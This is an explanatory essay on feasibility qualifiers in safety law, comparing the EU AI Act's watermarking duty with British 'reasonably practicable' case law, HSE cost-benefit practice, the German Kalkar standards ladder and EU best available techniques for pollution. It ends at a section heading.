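# Feasibility qualifiers in safety duties and AI commitments

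## What "feasible" and similar words leave open

A feasibility qualifier is a phrase that limits a duty to what is possible, or to what is possible at acceptable cost. British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Authorities in the European Union base permits for factories and power stations on the "best available techniques" for the industry. Firms that process personal data in the EU must take account of the "state of the art" when they secure it. Such phrases now appear in laws on artificial intelligence and in AI companies' own safety pledges. A generous reading of such a phrase requires little more of a firm than it does already, while a strict reading may require measures that only the best-equipped firm in its field has in place.

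Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is an example. From 2 August 2026, it applies to providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Providers are roughly the firms that develop an AI system and bring it to market under their own name. They must mark the output in a form that software can read, and make it detectable as artificial. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, their technical solutions must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers must also consider the peculiarities of each type of content, implementation costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

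Suppose that a firm runs an image generator and attaches a signed label to each file as metadata, which is data stored alongside the picture. The label is lost when a user takes a screenshot. A watermark in the pixels might survive the screenshot, but it takes engineers and computing time, and a determined attacker may still remove it. Nobody can tell from the article alone whether the firm has broken the law. Perhaps only two or three laboratories have a watermark that works well, or perhaps a good one came on the market a month after the generator did. If the firm replies that it cannot afford one, someone has to decide whether that is a valid excuse and whether to believe it. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a paper on this provision, attributes the industry's lack of a clear route to compliance to the absence of harmonised standards for the outputs themselves.

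The same four questions arise with every phrase of this kind:

1. What counts? Technical possibility may be enough to make a measure compulsory, or the firm may also be able to plead its cost.
2. Who is the comparator? Feasible may mean feasible for this firm, for a typical firm, or for the leader.
3. At what date does one judge? It could be when the firm designs the product, when it sells it, or for as long as people use it.
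4. Who decides, and who must prove it? If the evidence is inconclusive, one side has to lose.

### How the answers differ

The drafting often settles part of the question of cost. Article 50(2) names costs. So does the European Union's law on industrial pollution, *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), under which a technique is "available" only if the industry can use it "under economically and technically viable conditions". In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", because the owner may weigh the money, time and trouble of a precaution against the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introductory guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, still gives that passage as the definition. A text that mentions cost may still leave its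 weight open. A measure might stop being required as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit, or only when the cost exceeds the benefit by a wide margin, as in British law. Where a text uses the word "feasible" without mentioning money, lawyers can argue either way about whether cost counts.

The choice of comparator matters most to small firms, which may be unable to do what a large one does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) rule out that defence under Article 50(2) by treating technical feasibility as "an objective notion" that does not depend on the individual provider's resources and capabilities. This excludes the firm itself as the comparator but leaves open whether to use the typical firm or the leader, and other fields disagree on that point. HSE warns its inspectors against treating the leader's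 practice as the legal minimum; a high standard that a few employers have adopted becomes enforceable only once HSE has evaluated and recognised it as good practice. Bartels, Barth and colleagues' (2023) IT security guideline for the German industry association TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the best performance available on the market. The pollution directive uses the industry as a whole as the comparator, but also requires that the technique be "reasonably accessible to the operator", which makes the individual firm's circumstances relevant again.

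Sandra Schmitz argues in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that availability is objective, meaning that the technology must be on the market in general, regardless of a particular firm's means. She infers this from the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which lists the cost of implementation alongside the state of the art. Article 50(2) has the same structure, so the same reasoning applies. A provider's lack of money can matter, if at all, only through the words about cost.

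The date on which feasibility is judged deserves more attention than it gets. The GDPR's duty to build data protection into a system applies both when a firm chooses its means of processing and when the processing takes place. The EU's 1985 directive on product liability, by contrast, lets a manufacturer rely on the state of knowledge when it put the product into circulation. The two approaches may give much the same result for a technology that changes slowly, but they give different results for a generative model that stays in use while better marking methods come on the market. The European Commission expects providers to keep adapting their solutions in a "timely and proportionate manner". Judging feasibility at a later date does not always lead to stricter safety measures, though. HSE accepts that bringing older plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, and that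 firms may relax their controls if good evidence shows that a hazard is smaller than people had thought.

These words also leave open who decides what is feasible. British law puts the burden of proof on the employer, who must take the measure unless he can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Article 50(2) does not assign a burden of proof. The European Commission's guidelines on the article's meaning are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. In Germany, operators of critical infrastructure and their associations may propose security standards for their own sector, which the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, then approves. Schmitz points out that an association has an interest in winning approval for whatever it regards as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. That concern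 has some basis. According to Bartels and colleagues, when the BSI approved the first such standard in 2017, for water and sanitation, it remained unclear what criteria the sector had used to choose the measures and the agency had used to accept them.

A lax answer to one question can undo a strict answer to another. For example, a duty that disregards cost may still require very little of a weak firm if it measures each firm against its own capabilities. If the duty instead takes cost into account but measures every firm against the industry leader, it may require a lot of the whole industry.

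### Why legislators leave the gap

Legal scholars treat the choice of such wording as a case of rules versus standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever judges the act decides afterwards what a standard required. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of pollution of the water supply. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide afterwards whether the substance released was hazardous.

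Rules usually cost more to make than standards, because someone has to do the research first. Standards cost more to use, because every firm must work out what the words require of it, and every court or regulator must do so again. People are also more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires. So a rule is better when many firms face the same question and the answer stays the same, and a standard is better when cases are rare or differ from one another, or when the answer would be out of date by the time a rule was enacted.

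Kaplow adds that the distinction between rules and standards is one of degree and does not depend on the wording. If everyone knows that a court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, "hazardous" works almost as a rule, although the statute contains no list. Likewise, each guideline, technical standard or judgment that firms can read beforehand makes "feasible" work more like a rule, and much of the history of feasibility qualifiers consists of such changes. Kaplow also disputes the common belief that standards fit individual cases more closely than rules. Courts have limited time, and nobody commissions extensive expert studies for an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum. A regulator who asks what was feasible for one firm may well consider fewer facts than the drafter of a detailed rule would have.

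Legislators often prefer open phrases in technical fields, mostly because knowledge changes. The BSI explains that German statutes refer to the state of the art because technology develops faster than legislation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes a similar approach in EU product law, where essential requirements should state the results to achieve, or the risks to address, and leave the technical solutions to harmonised standards. The same paper notes that this delegation has a limit, because standardisation bodies in the EU typically avoid hard normative questions. They may be able to specify how to measure an AI system's robustness, but someone else may have to decide how much robustness is enough.

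Firms also differ, so a measure that suits a refinery may make no sense in a bakery. HSE values "reasonably practicable" because it lets the regulator set a goal and leave the method to the employer. Finally, an absolute duty may be impossible to perform. The European Commission understands robustness, in the marking duty, to cover adversarial attacks as well as ordinary alterations. Without a qualifier, a provider would be in breach as soon as one skilled attacker removed the mark from one picture. Every provider would then be in breach, and the authorities would have to choose whom to pursue on some ground other than the law.

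### The German ladder

Such wording creates uncertainty, and in 1978 a German court had to decide whether a legislature may impose that uncertainty where the stakes are very high. German authorities had granted a first partial construction permit in December 1972 for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The administrative appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for so dangerous a technology, and referred the matter to a higher court.

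In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear safety statute that used undefined terms. The judges acknowledged that such terms shift the task of giving the law its content from the legislature to the authorities and, if there is litigation, to the courts. But they held that fixing nuclear safety by rigid rules, if that were possible at all, would be "regression at the expense of safety", because open wording could keep up with the science and so protected citizens better. They were willing to accept some legal uncertainty where the alternative was an impractical regulation or none.

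In this reasoning, they set out three phrases a legislature can choose from. German lawyers have used the phrases as a ranked scale ever since.

The lowest step is the generally accepted rules of technology. At this step, an authority only needs to find out what most practitioners think. Schmitz adds that German technical standards, the DIN norms, are presumed to express these rules, though a party can rebut the presumption. The test is easy to apply but lags behind the technology.

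The next stricter standard is the state of the art. It can require measures that are not yet generally recognized or confirmed in practice, so the duty moves closer to the front of technical development. But the facts become harder to establish, because an authority cannot rely on counting opinions and has to enter into disputes among engineers.

The highest step is the state of science and technology, which the Atomic Energy Act required. According to Schmitz, this standard requires the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for, whether or not they are technically feasible and available. Strictly, it is not a feasibility qualifier, because if science shows that a precaution is necessary and nobody can yet build it, the plant cannot go ahead until someone can. But the standard does not demand zero risk. The German Constitutional Court allowed a licence where the authority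 could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty, provided that the probability of an accident was as low as possible, and lower still the graver the possible harm.

Bartels and colleagues describe how an IT security measure usually moves down the ladder as it ages: it begins in research, becomes state of the art when it enters the market, and joins the accepted rules as it spreads and proves itself. If experts lose confidence in it, firms should stop using it, even if it is still on sale. Market entry is easy to observe, but the later move from state of the art to accepted rule is not, so the guideline assesses it with an average score from a questionnaire on expert recognition and proof in practice.

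Schmitz argues that the ladder suits every field of technology and could serve EU law too. That may be right, but a German judgment does not bind the Court of Justice, and the AI Act's phrase in Article 50(2), the "generally acknowledged state of the art", fits the ladder awkwardly. In the Kalkar scheme, general acknowledgment defines the lowest step, while "state of the art" is the middle one. The European Commission explains the Act's phrase as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings, is accepted as good practice, and need not include research still at the experimental stage. A provider who stresses "generally acknowledged" can wait until most experts agree on a watermarking method, while an authority that stresses "state of the art" would expect the provider to act soon after the method comes on the market.

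### The main phrases

The table gives the field each phrase comes from and the AI text that uses it or comes closest. Apart from Article 50(2), the AI provisions are the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

| Phrase | Legal field | AI text with the phrase or a close relative |
|---|---|---|
| So far as is reasonably practicable | British workplace safety law | Close relative: the European Commission accepts, for Article 50(2), that costs may be "disproportionate to marginal gains" |
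| Best available techniques | EU industrial pollution law | Close relative: the European Commission ties "technically feasible" in Article 50(2) to currently available technology |
| Generally accepted rules of technology | German building law | Close relative: harmonised standards under the AI Act |
| State of the art | EU data protection and IT security law; German pollution law | AI Act, Articles 8 and 50(2): "generally acknowledged state of the art" |
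| State of science and technology | German nuclear law | No counterpart in Article 50(2) |
| Where, or as far as, technically feasible | EU data protection law, on moving data between services | AI Act, Articles 9 and 50(2) |
| As far as possible | EU product safety law, including medical devices | Close relative: AI Act, Article 15, "as resilient as possible" against errors |

Some of these phrases overlap. Germany's pollution statute uses both "state of the art" and "best available techniques", and Schmitz reports a consensus that the statute's state of the art is at least as demanding as its best available techniques. "Reasonably practicable" has no fixed place on the German ladder because it weighs cost against risk rather than ranking technologies by maturity. It may require less than the accepted rules of the trade when the risk is small and more when it is large.

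## How British law weighs risk against cost

Parliament put the idea of reasonable practicability into the Coal Mines Act 1911, which applied to the death that led to the *Edwards* case of 1949.

### Two deaths underground

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay with no timber or lining, and it gave way along a hidden flaw, a slippery surface left by a fossilised tree. The 1911 Act required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. To escape a civil claim, the owner had to prove that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

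In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board argued that the wall had seemed strong and firm. It also argued that if the Board had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected the cost argument because only the roads that needed support were in question. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must make a computation, with the "quantum of risk" on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it on the other. The owner has a defence if the two are in gross disproportion, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must make this computation before the accident.

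The National Coal Board had not weighed the risk against the cost. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short summary of the case, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board therefore lost without anyone having to show that support would have been cheap.

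UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide from the British pipeline operators' trade association, still quotes another passage from the judgment, under which cost carries less weight as the risk increases. The Ministry of Defence (2019) teaches its staff that HSE will not consider the size or finances of the duty holder, the firm or person who owes the duty. A small firm can therefore argue that a measure costs too much for the risk it removes, but it cannot cite its own limited means.

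In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), five years after *Edwards*, the employer won. A roof fall had killed a miner, and the cause was again a hidden flaw, an unusual geological condition called slickenside that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. According to the law report, ICLR's *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954), the company had a system of tapping its roofs but did not prop them. The claimant's lawyers argued that it could have propped every roof, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

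The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Mance later set out its reasoning in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011). Lord Reid had held that an owner must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He took into account that the danger was very rare and that propping would have meant considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. The props would also have fallen well short of complete protection and given the miners a false sense of security.

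Neither owner could have seen the flaw, so foresight of the particular fall does not explain why the Coal Board lost and Gotham won. The Coal Board could have taken an ordinary precaution that it already used on most of its roads but had not thought of using here. Gotham could only have propped everything, against a danger that it could not locate and that the props might not have stopped. Half of Lord Reid's reasons concern how much good the props would have done rather than their cost, so they fit Asquith's weighing of risk against sacrifice well enough. Lord Keith, however, knew of no general rule that could safely measure such a duty, and he could not accept that everything depended on the proportion between risk and sacrifice.

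### What an inspector does

HSE has built a procedure around Asquith's computation, but in most cases its inspectors never do the calculation. They begin with relevant good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as the standards that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. These standards may come from HSE's own guidance, a standards body or a trade federation, or they may be established but unwritten industry practice. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If HSE prosecutes a firm that ignored the relevant part of a code, the court will find the firm at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A firm that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers.

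Before HSE recognises a practice as good practice, it considers the risks, the sacrifice, the benefits and whether the measures are technically feasible. It prefers practices that remove a hazard to those that rely on procedures or protective equipment. Because HSE has already weighed risk against cost, the firm need not do so again. In Kaplow's terms, good practice brings an open standard close to a rule. A firm may use another method if it can show that the resulting risk is no greater, but HSE does not accept a cost calculation as an argument for doing less.

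Good practice may not be enough where a single event could kill many people, and a new technology may have no established good practice. The inspector then asks what else the firm could do. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE gave operators of major chemical sites two questions to answer, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first by systematically listing possible measures. HSE expected only a minority of operators to find none short of closing the plant.

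For each measure on the list, the operator estimates how much risk it would remove from the plant as it stands. This means estimating how often the accident would happen and how many casualties it would cause. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for its inspectors of hazardous installations, tells them to look separately at individual risk, which is the risk to the person most exposed, and societal risk, which also depends on how many people one event could harm. If the measure is reasonably practicable on either count, the operator must take it. A measure that shifts risk from one group to another is credited only with the net reduction. In HSE's example, storing a dangerous substance in drums instead of in bulk makes a site's neighbours safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger.

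Then the operator works out the cost. HSE's rules for this appear in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), the pipeline operators' copy of a draft HSE document. The operator may count installation, operation, training, extra maintenance, and any business it loses if the plant has to stop for the work. It may not count a deluxe version of the measure or costs that fall on other people, and it must subtract any savings. If oil stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform, the operator may count little more than the interest on the delay, because it can still sell the oil later.

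The last step is the test of gross disproportion, which can require a firm to take a measure that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. HSE's staff express the margin as a disproportion factor, and a firm may refuse a measure only if its cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by that factor. With a factor of three, for example, a firm must spend up to £3 for every £1 of benefit.

### Three bands of risk

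The size of the factor should depend on how dangerous the plant is to begin with. HSE sorts risks into three bands. If a risk is unacceptable, the firm must reduce it almost regardless of cost, and no calculation can justify leaving it as it is. If a risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice is normally enough. Risks in the wide band between are tolerable only if the firm has made them as low as reasonably practicable, and most arguments about cost concern risks in this band. For individual risk, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limits between the bands as a yearly chance of death.

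Near the bottom of the middle band, HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations use a factor of at least 1 and possibly 2. At the upper limit they use at least 10, and between these points they rely on professional judgement. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

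These are rules of thumb. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. Even the status of the number ten is uncertain, because the hazardous-installations inspectors treat it as the minimum at the upper limit, while the draft checklist calls any factor above ten "unlikely".

The duty also applies in the lowest band, where risks are already broadly acceptable. HSE may decide not to pursue a firm for failing to make a small further reduction in such a risk, but the law still requires the reduction if it is reasonably practicable.

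### A worked example

The draft checklist includes an HSE example in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant has an estimated lifetime of 25 years, so its chance of ever exploding is about 1 in 4,000. The question is how much the company should be ready to spend to remove the risk completely.

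HSE took its money values from a study of what people are willing to pay for safety. The value of a prevented fatality, £1.25 million in the draft, is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer death, not the price of a particular person's life. For each kind of casualty, the expected benefit is the number of people × the value per person × the yearly frequency × 25 years.

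| Harm prevented | People | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

Because so many people could die, HSE applies a factor of ten, and a company that wants a smaller one has to justify it. The general formula is:

maximum spend = disproportion factor × yearly frequency × years × total value of the harm

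Here that is 10 × 1/100,000 × 25 × £32.8 million, or £82,000.

Real safety measures rarely remove a risk completely. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose a new shut-off valve would halve the chance of an explosion, a benefit worth £4,100. If the valve costs £30,000, the cost is about seven times the benefit, and the company must install it. If it costs £60,000, the ratio is nearly fifteen, and the company may refuse. If the factor were two instead of ten, the company could refuse the £30,000 valve too.

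The money values are out of date. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts the value of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The deaths alone would therefore justify spending about £113,000, compared with £62,500 under the draft's figure. HSE also allows firms to discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year, but its example doesn't do this. Discounting at that rate would reduce the £8,200 to about £6,800 and the most the company had to spend to about £68,000.

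### Must the disproportion be "gross"?

In this example, the word "gross" determines whether the company must pay for a measure costing between £8,200 and £82,000. The word comes from Asquith's judgment, not from the statutory phrase.

HSE insists that the disproportion must be gross in every case. Gilles (2002) lends this some support in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, which found that English judges who weigh costs and benefits often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately, and not just marginally, greater than its benefits. There are also good reasons for a margin. The firm that saves the money usually doesn't suffer the accident itself, and the estimates are so rough that, as HSE tells its inspectors, a cost-benefit ratio of two may not differ significantly from a ratio of one.

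The case against this view comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker*. The Court of Appeal had required "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh a precaution. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute requires the employer only to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal had relied on remarks in two cases older than *Marshall*, in which Lord Reid asked only whether the precaution would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. An economist might add that a pound spent on removing ten pence worth of risk could probably save more lives elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025 similarly criticised excessive spending on nuclear safety.

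Lord Mance's remark was not essential to the result. He had already decided the appeal on the meaning of "safe", and he said that the Court of Appeal's reading of the qualifier did not strictly arise. HSE has kept "gross" in its guidance to inspectors, so a firm that cited Lord Mance to an inspector would be taking a considerable risk. But the legal basis for a factor of ten is weaker than HSE's confident wording suggests.

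### The challenge from Brussels

In March 2005, the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The EU's Framework Directive on safety at work requires employers to protect their staff from harm in everything connected with the job. According to HSE's summary of the complaint, the Commission thought that Britain had implemented the directive defectively because the Act included this qualifier and the directive did not.

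Britain defended the phrase by stressing how strict it was. According to Old Square Chambers' *Being Reasonable* (2020), an analysis by barristers, Britain's lawyers told the Court that an employer could escape liability only if there was a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, rejected the Commission's argument that the directive required strict liability, meaning liability without fault. He was more critical of the arguments that British law allowed employers to use in their defence.

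The Court dismissed the Commission's case on 14 June 2007. That day HSE, the British regulator, said in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the Court had upheld a key element of British law. Britain did keep its phrase, but the European Court of Justice (2007) held only that the Commission had not established "to the requisite legal standard" that Britain had failed in its obligations. The Court did not rule that gross disproportion is the right test or that cost may limit other European safety duties.

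### When an official code falls behind

A firm that follows good practice need not weigh risk against cost itself, but knowledge of a danger may grow while the official standard stays the same, as it did in *Baker*. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. She worked for 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels and lost some of her hearing. A government code of 1972 set the limit for an eight-hour day at 90 decibels. The difference is larger than it looks, because every three decibels double the energy of the sound. But in July 1976 a new British Standard gave employers a method of estimating how many workers would suffer hearing damage at levels below the limit.

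The Court of Appeal held her employer liable from January 1978. It held that what is objectively safe does not change with time, and that an official body's opinion that a risk was acceptable had no bearing on what was reasonably practicable. The UK Supreme Court reversed this in 2011 by three votes to two. The majority held that courts must judge both safety and reasonable practicability by the general knowledge and standards of the time. The code was clear official guidance, and an average employer could rely on it until 1988, when a European proposal for a lower limit became generally known in Britain. The majority allowed two more years to introduce protection, so an average employer had no liability before 1990.

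Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought that by 1976 employers should have known from the code and other published material that noise below 90 decibels could damage hearing, and could have provided ear protection without inordinate cost. That is a strong point, because ear protectors are among the cheapest precautions in any factory. The majority answered that an employer should keep up to date but need not do the regulator's research. Lord Mance thought the Court of Appeal's approach would have made employers commission expert advice when nobody expected them to.

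Two of the companies could have been liable earlier, from 1985, because they knew more about the danger. A firm that had looked into it owed its workers more than one that had left the question to the government. Meridian's parent group had received internal advice in 1983 to provide hearing protectors at 85 to 90 decibels. At Pretty Polly, an internal memorandum of December 1982 contained a table in which 10% of workers suffered hearing damage after 40 years at 85 decibels.

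*Baker* is in some tension with HSE's instruction that firms must show their good practice is up to date and keep their risks under review as knowledge advances. The two are compatible up to a point, because the judges were deciding whether to award damages for past conduct under an official limit that was still in force, whereas an inspector can demand improvements from now on. But a firm that follows a current code has a good defence even if specialists already doubt the code, so much depends on how quickly the regulator revises it. For example, employers did not have to make workers wear ear protectors at 85 decibels until 2005, almost thirty years after the British Standard.

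### Where the computation is weak

The £82,000 in HSE's example, or £3,280 a year over 25 years, is a small sum for a plant that could kill 20 people. The arithmetic is correct, and the sum is small because the accident is so unlikely. But the calculation gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of 20 deaths the same weight as a 1 in 5,000 chance of one death, and many people would regard the single large accident as worse. HSE tries to allow for this by giving more weight to hazards such as a major explosion in a built-up area, and its inspectors may raise the factor where there is a school or a hospital nearby, but it has never settled how much more weight to give. The withdrawn guidance on chemical sites reported that research had questioned building a special aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and it told assessors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

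The frequency may be little better than a guess, and HSE accepts that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion is ten times as likely as the analysts think, the company in the example must spend up to £820,000. If it is ten times less likely, the limit is £8,200. HSE therefore asks firms to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. It takes a precautionary approach where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure because of its cost. Where the possible consequences are grave, it also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. These instructions are sensible, but a firm that follows them largely sets the computation aside. A new technology with no record of accidents may have no usable frequency or established good practice, and the decision then rests on the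 inspector's judgement.

HSE lets the operator decide how to demonstrate that its risks are ALARP. The operator chooses which accidents to analyse, which measures to list, and what frequencies and costs to enter, and it can bias the result at each step. Some firms have used the method in reverse, to justify removing an existing safeguard. Inspectors look for inflated costs and forgotten benefits, and HSE has commissioned databases of possible measures and their prices for assessors to compare with the operator's list. Measures missing from the list are harder to notice. Under HSE's instructions, the risks are ALARP if neither the operator nor the inspectors can identify a further measure that seems reasonable at first sight.

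## How the EU writes down the best available techniques

Under the EU's law on industrial pollution, the analysis covers a whole industry, whereas ALARP leaves much of it to the individual operator. Officials, companies and environmental groups compare plants of the same kind, agree on what the good ones achieve, and publish the result as numerical ranges that authorities across the EU use in their permits.

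### What the three words mean

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, a 2010 pollution law, defines each word of "best available techniques" (BAT) separately. "Techniques" covers equipment, such as a better burner, and also the way a firm designs, builds, maintains, runs and dismantles a plant, so a maintenance schedule counts as a technique.

"Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole. In 2024 the EU added that this includes human health and the climate. The words "as a whole" matter because reducing one kind of pollution may increase another. For example, a power station can cut its nitrogen oxide emissions by injecting ammonia into the flue gas, but some of the ammonia then escapes through the chimney. The EU's conclusions for power stations therefore set a range for ammonia emissions as well.

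Most of the argument about money is about the word "available". A technique is available if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry use it under viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages. It doesn't have to be used or made in the EU yet, as long as the operator can reasonably obtain it. A technique that hasn't been commercially developed counts only as "emerging", however promising it looks.

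The EU therefore considers cost for the sector as a whole, before any particular plant applies for a permit. An operator cannot get a technique removed from the list by citing its own finances. It also usually cannot argue, as a British firm can, that a measure costs too much for the risk at its own site. The directive mostly confines that kind of argument to derogations, which are official permissions for one plant to exceed the normal range.

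### From guidance to binding reference

Since a 1996 directive, the EU has collected this kind of knowledge in BAT reference documents, or BREFs, each of which covers one industry or activity. A BREF describes the techniques that plants use, what the plants emit and consume, which techniques the drafters considered, and which they found to be BAT. Under the 1996 directive, authorities had to base permit limits on BAT and take the BREF into account, but the law did not bind them to the BREF's figures.

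Since the 2010 directive, the European Commission has adopted the central part of each BREF, the BAT conclusions, as a legal act. These conclusions are "the reference for setting the permit conditions", and they contain the ranges of emission levels associated with BAT (BAT-AELs). Permit limits must normally keep a plant's emissions within those ranges. The conclusions bind the member states and affect operators through their permits.

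The ranges became binding on each industry only when the Commission adopted new conclusions for it. Until then, the conclusions in older BREFs served as a reference for permits, but permit limits did not have to respect their ranges. Large combustion plants, those with a rated thermal input of 50 megawatts or more, got binding ranges in 2017.

Authorities may still set stricter limits than BAT can achieve, and may base a permit on a technique that the conclusions do not describe. If the conclusions do not cover a process, the authority has to determine BAT itself after consulting the operator, which brings back the case-by-case method.

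### How plant data become a range

Every revision starts with an exchange of information between member states, the industry, environmental groups, the Commission and, since 2024, the EU's chemicals agency. They collect figures on what plants emit, averaged over short and long periods, and record the conditions of each measurement. They also collect data on energy, water, raw materials and waste, and on whether each technique is technically and economically viable. A technical working group then uses this information to write a draft.

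The working group first has to decide which techniques count as BAT. For nitrogen oxides from coal, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021), which contains the current conclusions for large combustion plants, lists five options:

- optimising the combustion itself;
- other changes in the furnace, such as burners that form less nitrogen oxide;
- injecting ammonia or a similar chemical without a catalyst;
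- injecting it with a catalyst, which is called selective catalytic reduction;
- systems that remove nitrogen and sulphur oxides together.

A plant uses one or more of the listed techniques. The list is "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive", and an operator may use another technique that protects the environment at least as well.

A note beside each technique describes where it will work. Injection without a catalyst may fail in a boiler with a very large cross-section, because the ammonia does not mix evenly with the gas. The catalytic method is not generally applicable to plants below 100 megawatts, and there may be "technical and economic restrictions" on fitting it to older plants that run for only a few hundred hours a year. The working group considers cost again in these notes, this time for a class of plant within the sector.

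The working group then sets the range. The directive defines a BAT-AEL as the range of emissions that plants produce in normal operation when they use one or more of the best available techniques. The benchmark is therefore a set of well-performing plants, not the industry average. The definition gives no percentile or other formula for setting the ends of the range, so the working group has to judge which plants belong in the set and whether an unusually low figure reflects the technique or some advantage that other plants lack.

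The table shows the resulting ranges for nitrogen oxides from coal, as yearly averages in milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas. The first two rows also cover lignite, a soft brown coal. The last row covers only boilers that burn hard coal as a fine powder.

| Rated thermal input | New plant | Existing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 MW | 100–150 | 100–270 |
| 100 to 300 MW | 50–100 | 100–180 |
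| 300 MW or more, pulverised coal | 65–85 | 65–150 |

Each plant is compared with a good plant of roughly the same size and age. A large existing boiler may emit up to 150 milligrams, but a new one of the same type must stay below 85. The conclusions thus specify in advance how far an old plant has to match a modern one, whereas HSE leaves that question to its inspectors.

These numbers would mean little without rules of measurement, because an operator could lower the concentration of a pollutant simply by blowing more air into the flue gas. The conclusions therefore convert each reading to a standard oxygen content, which is 6% for solid fuels:

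corrected emission = measured emission × (21 − 6) / (21 − measured oxygen in %)

The number 21 is the percentage of oxygen in ordinary air. If a monitor shows 110 milligrams at 9% oxygen, the corrected figure is 110 × 15/12, or 137.5. If the operator adds air until the oxygen reaches 12%, the monitor will show 82.5 milligrams, but the corrected figure will still be 137.5.

The conclusions themselves contain some exceptions. For an existing large boiler that burns powdered coal or lignite, the upper end of the range for sulphur dioxide is normally 130 milligrams, as a yearly average. A plant built specifically to burn local lignite may emit up to 320 with its existing desulphurisation system if it can show that it cannot meet the normal range for "techno-economic reasons". This exception gives individual plants a feasibility defence, even though the document's main purpose is to settle feasibility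 for all plants.

### From the working group to the vote

The EU General Court's *Poland v Commission* (2021) describes a procedure with two stages. In the first, industry and environmental groups help to write the BREF. This technical stage ends when a forum of these groups and the member states gives its opinion on the final draft. In the second, the Commission submits the BAT conclusions to a committee on which only the member states sit. If a qualified majority is in favour, the Commission adopts the conclusions as law and publishes them.

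For large combustion plants, the forum gave its opinion on 20 October 2016. The Commission sent the committee a draft in March 2017, and the member states voted on an amended version on 28 April. The Commission adopted the conclusions on 31 July and published them on 17 August.

Within four years of the conclusions' publication, the authority must reconsider all the permit conditions of every plant whose main activity the conclusions cover, update those conditions where necessary, and ensure that the plant complies. Existing combustion plants therefore had until 17 August 2021 to comply.

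### From the range to the limit in a permit

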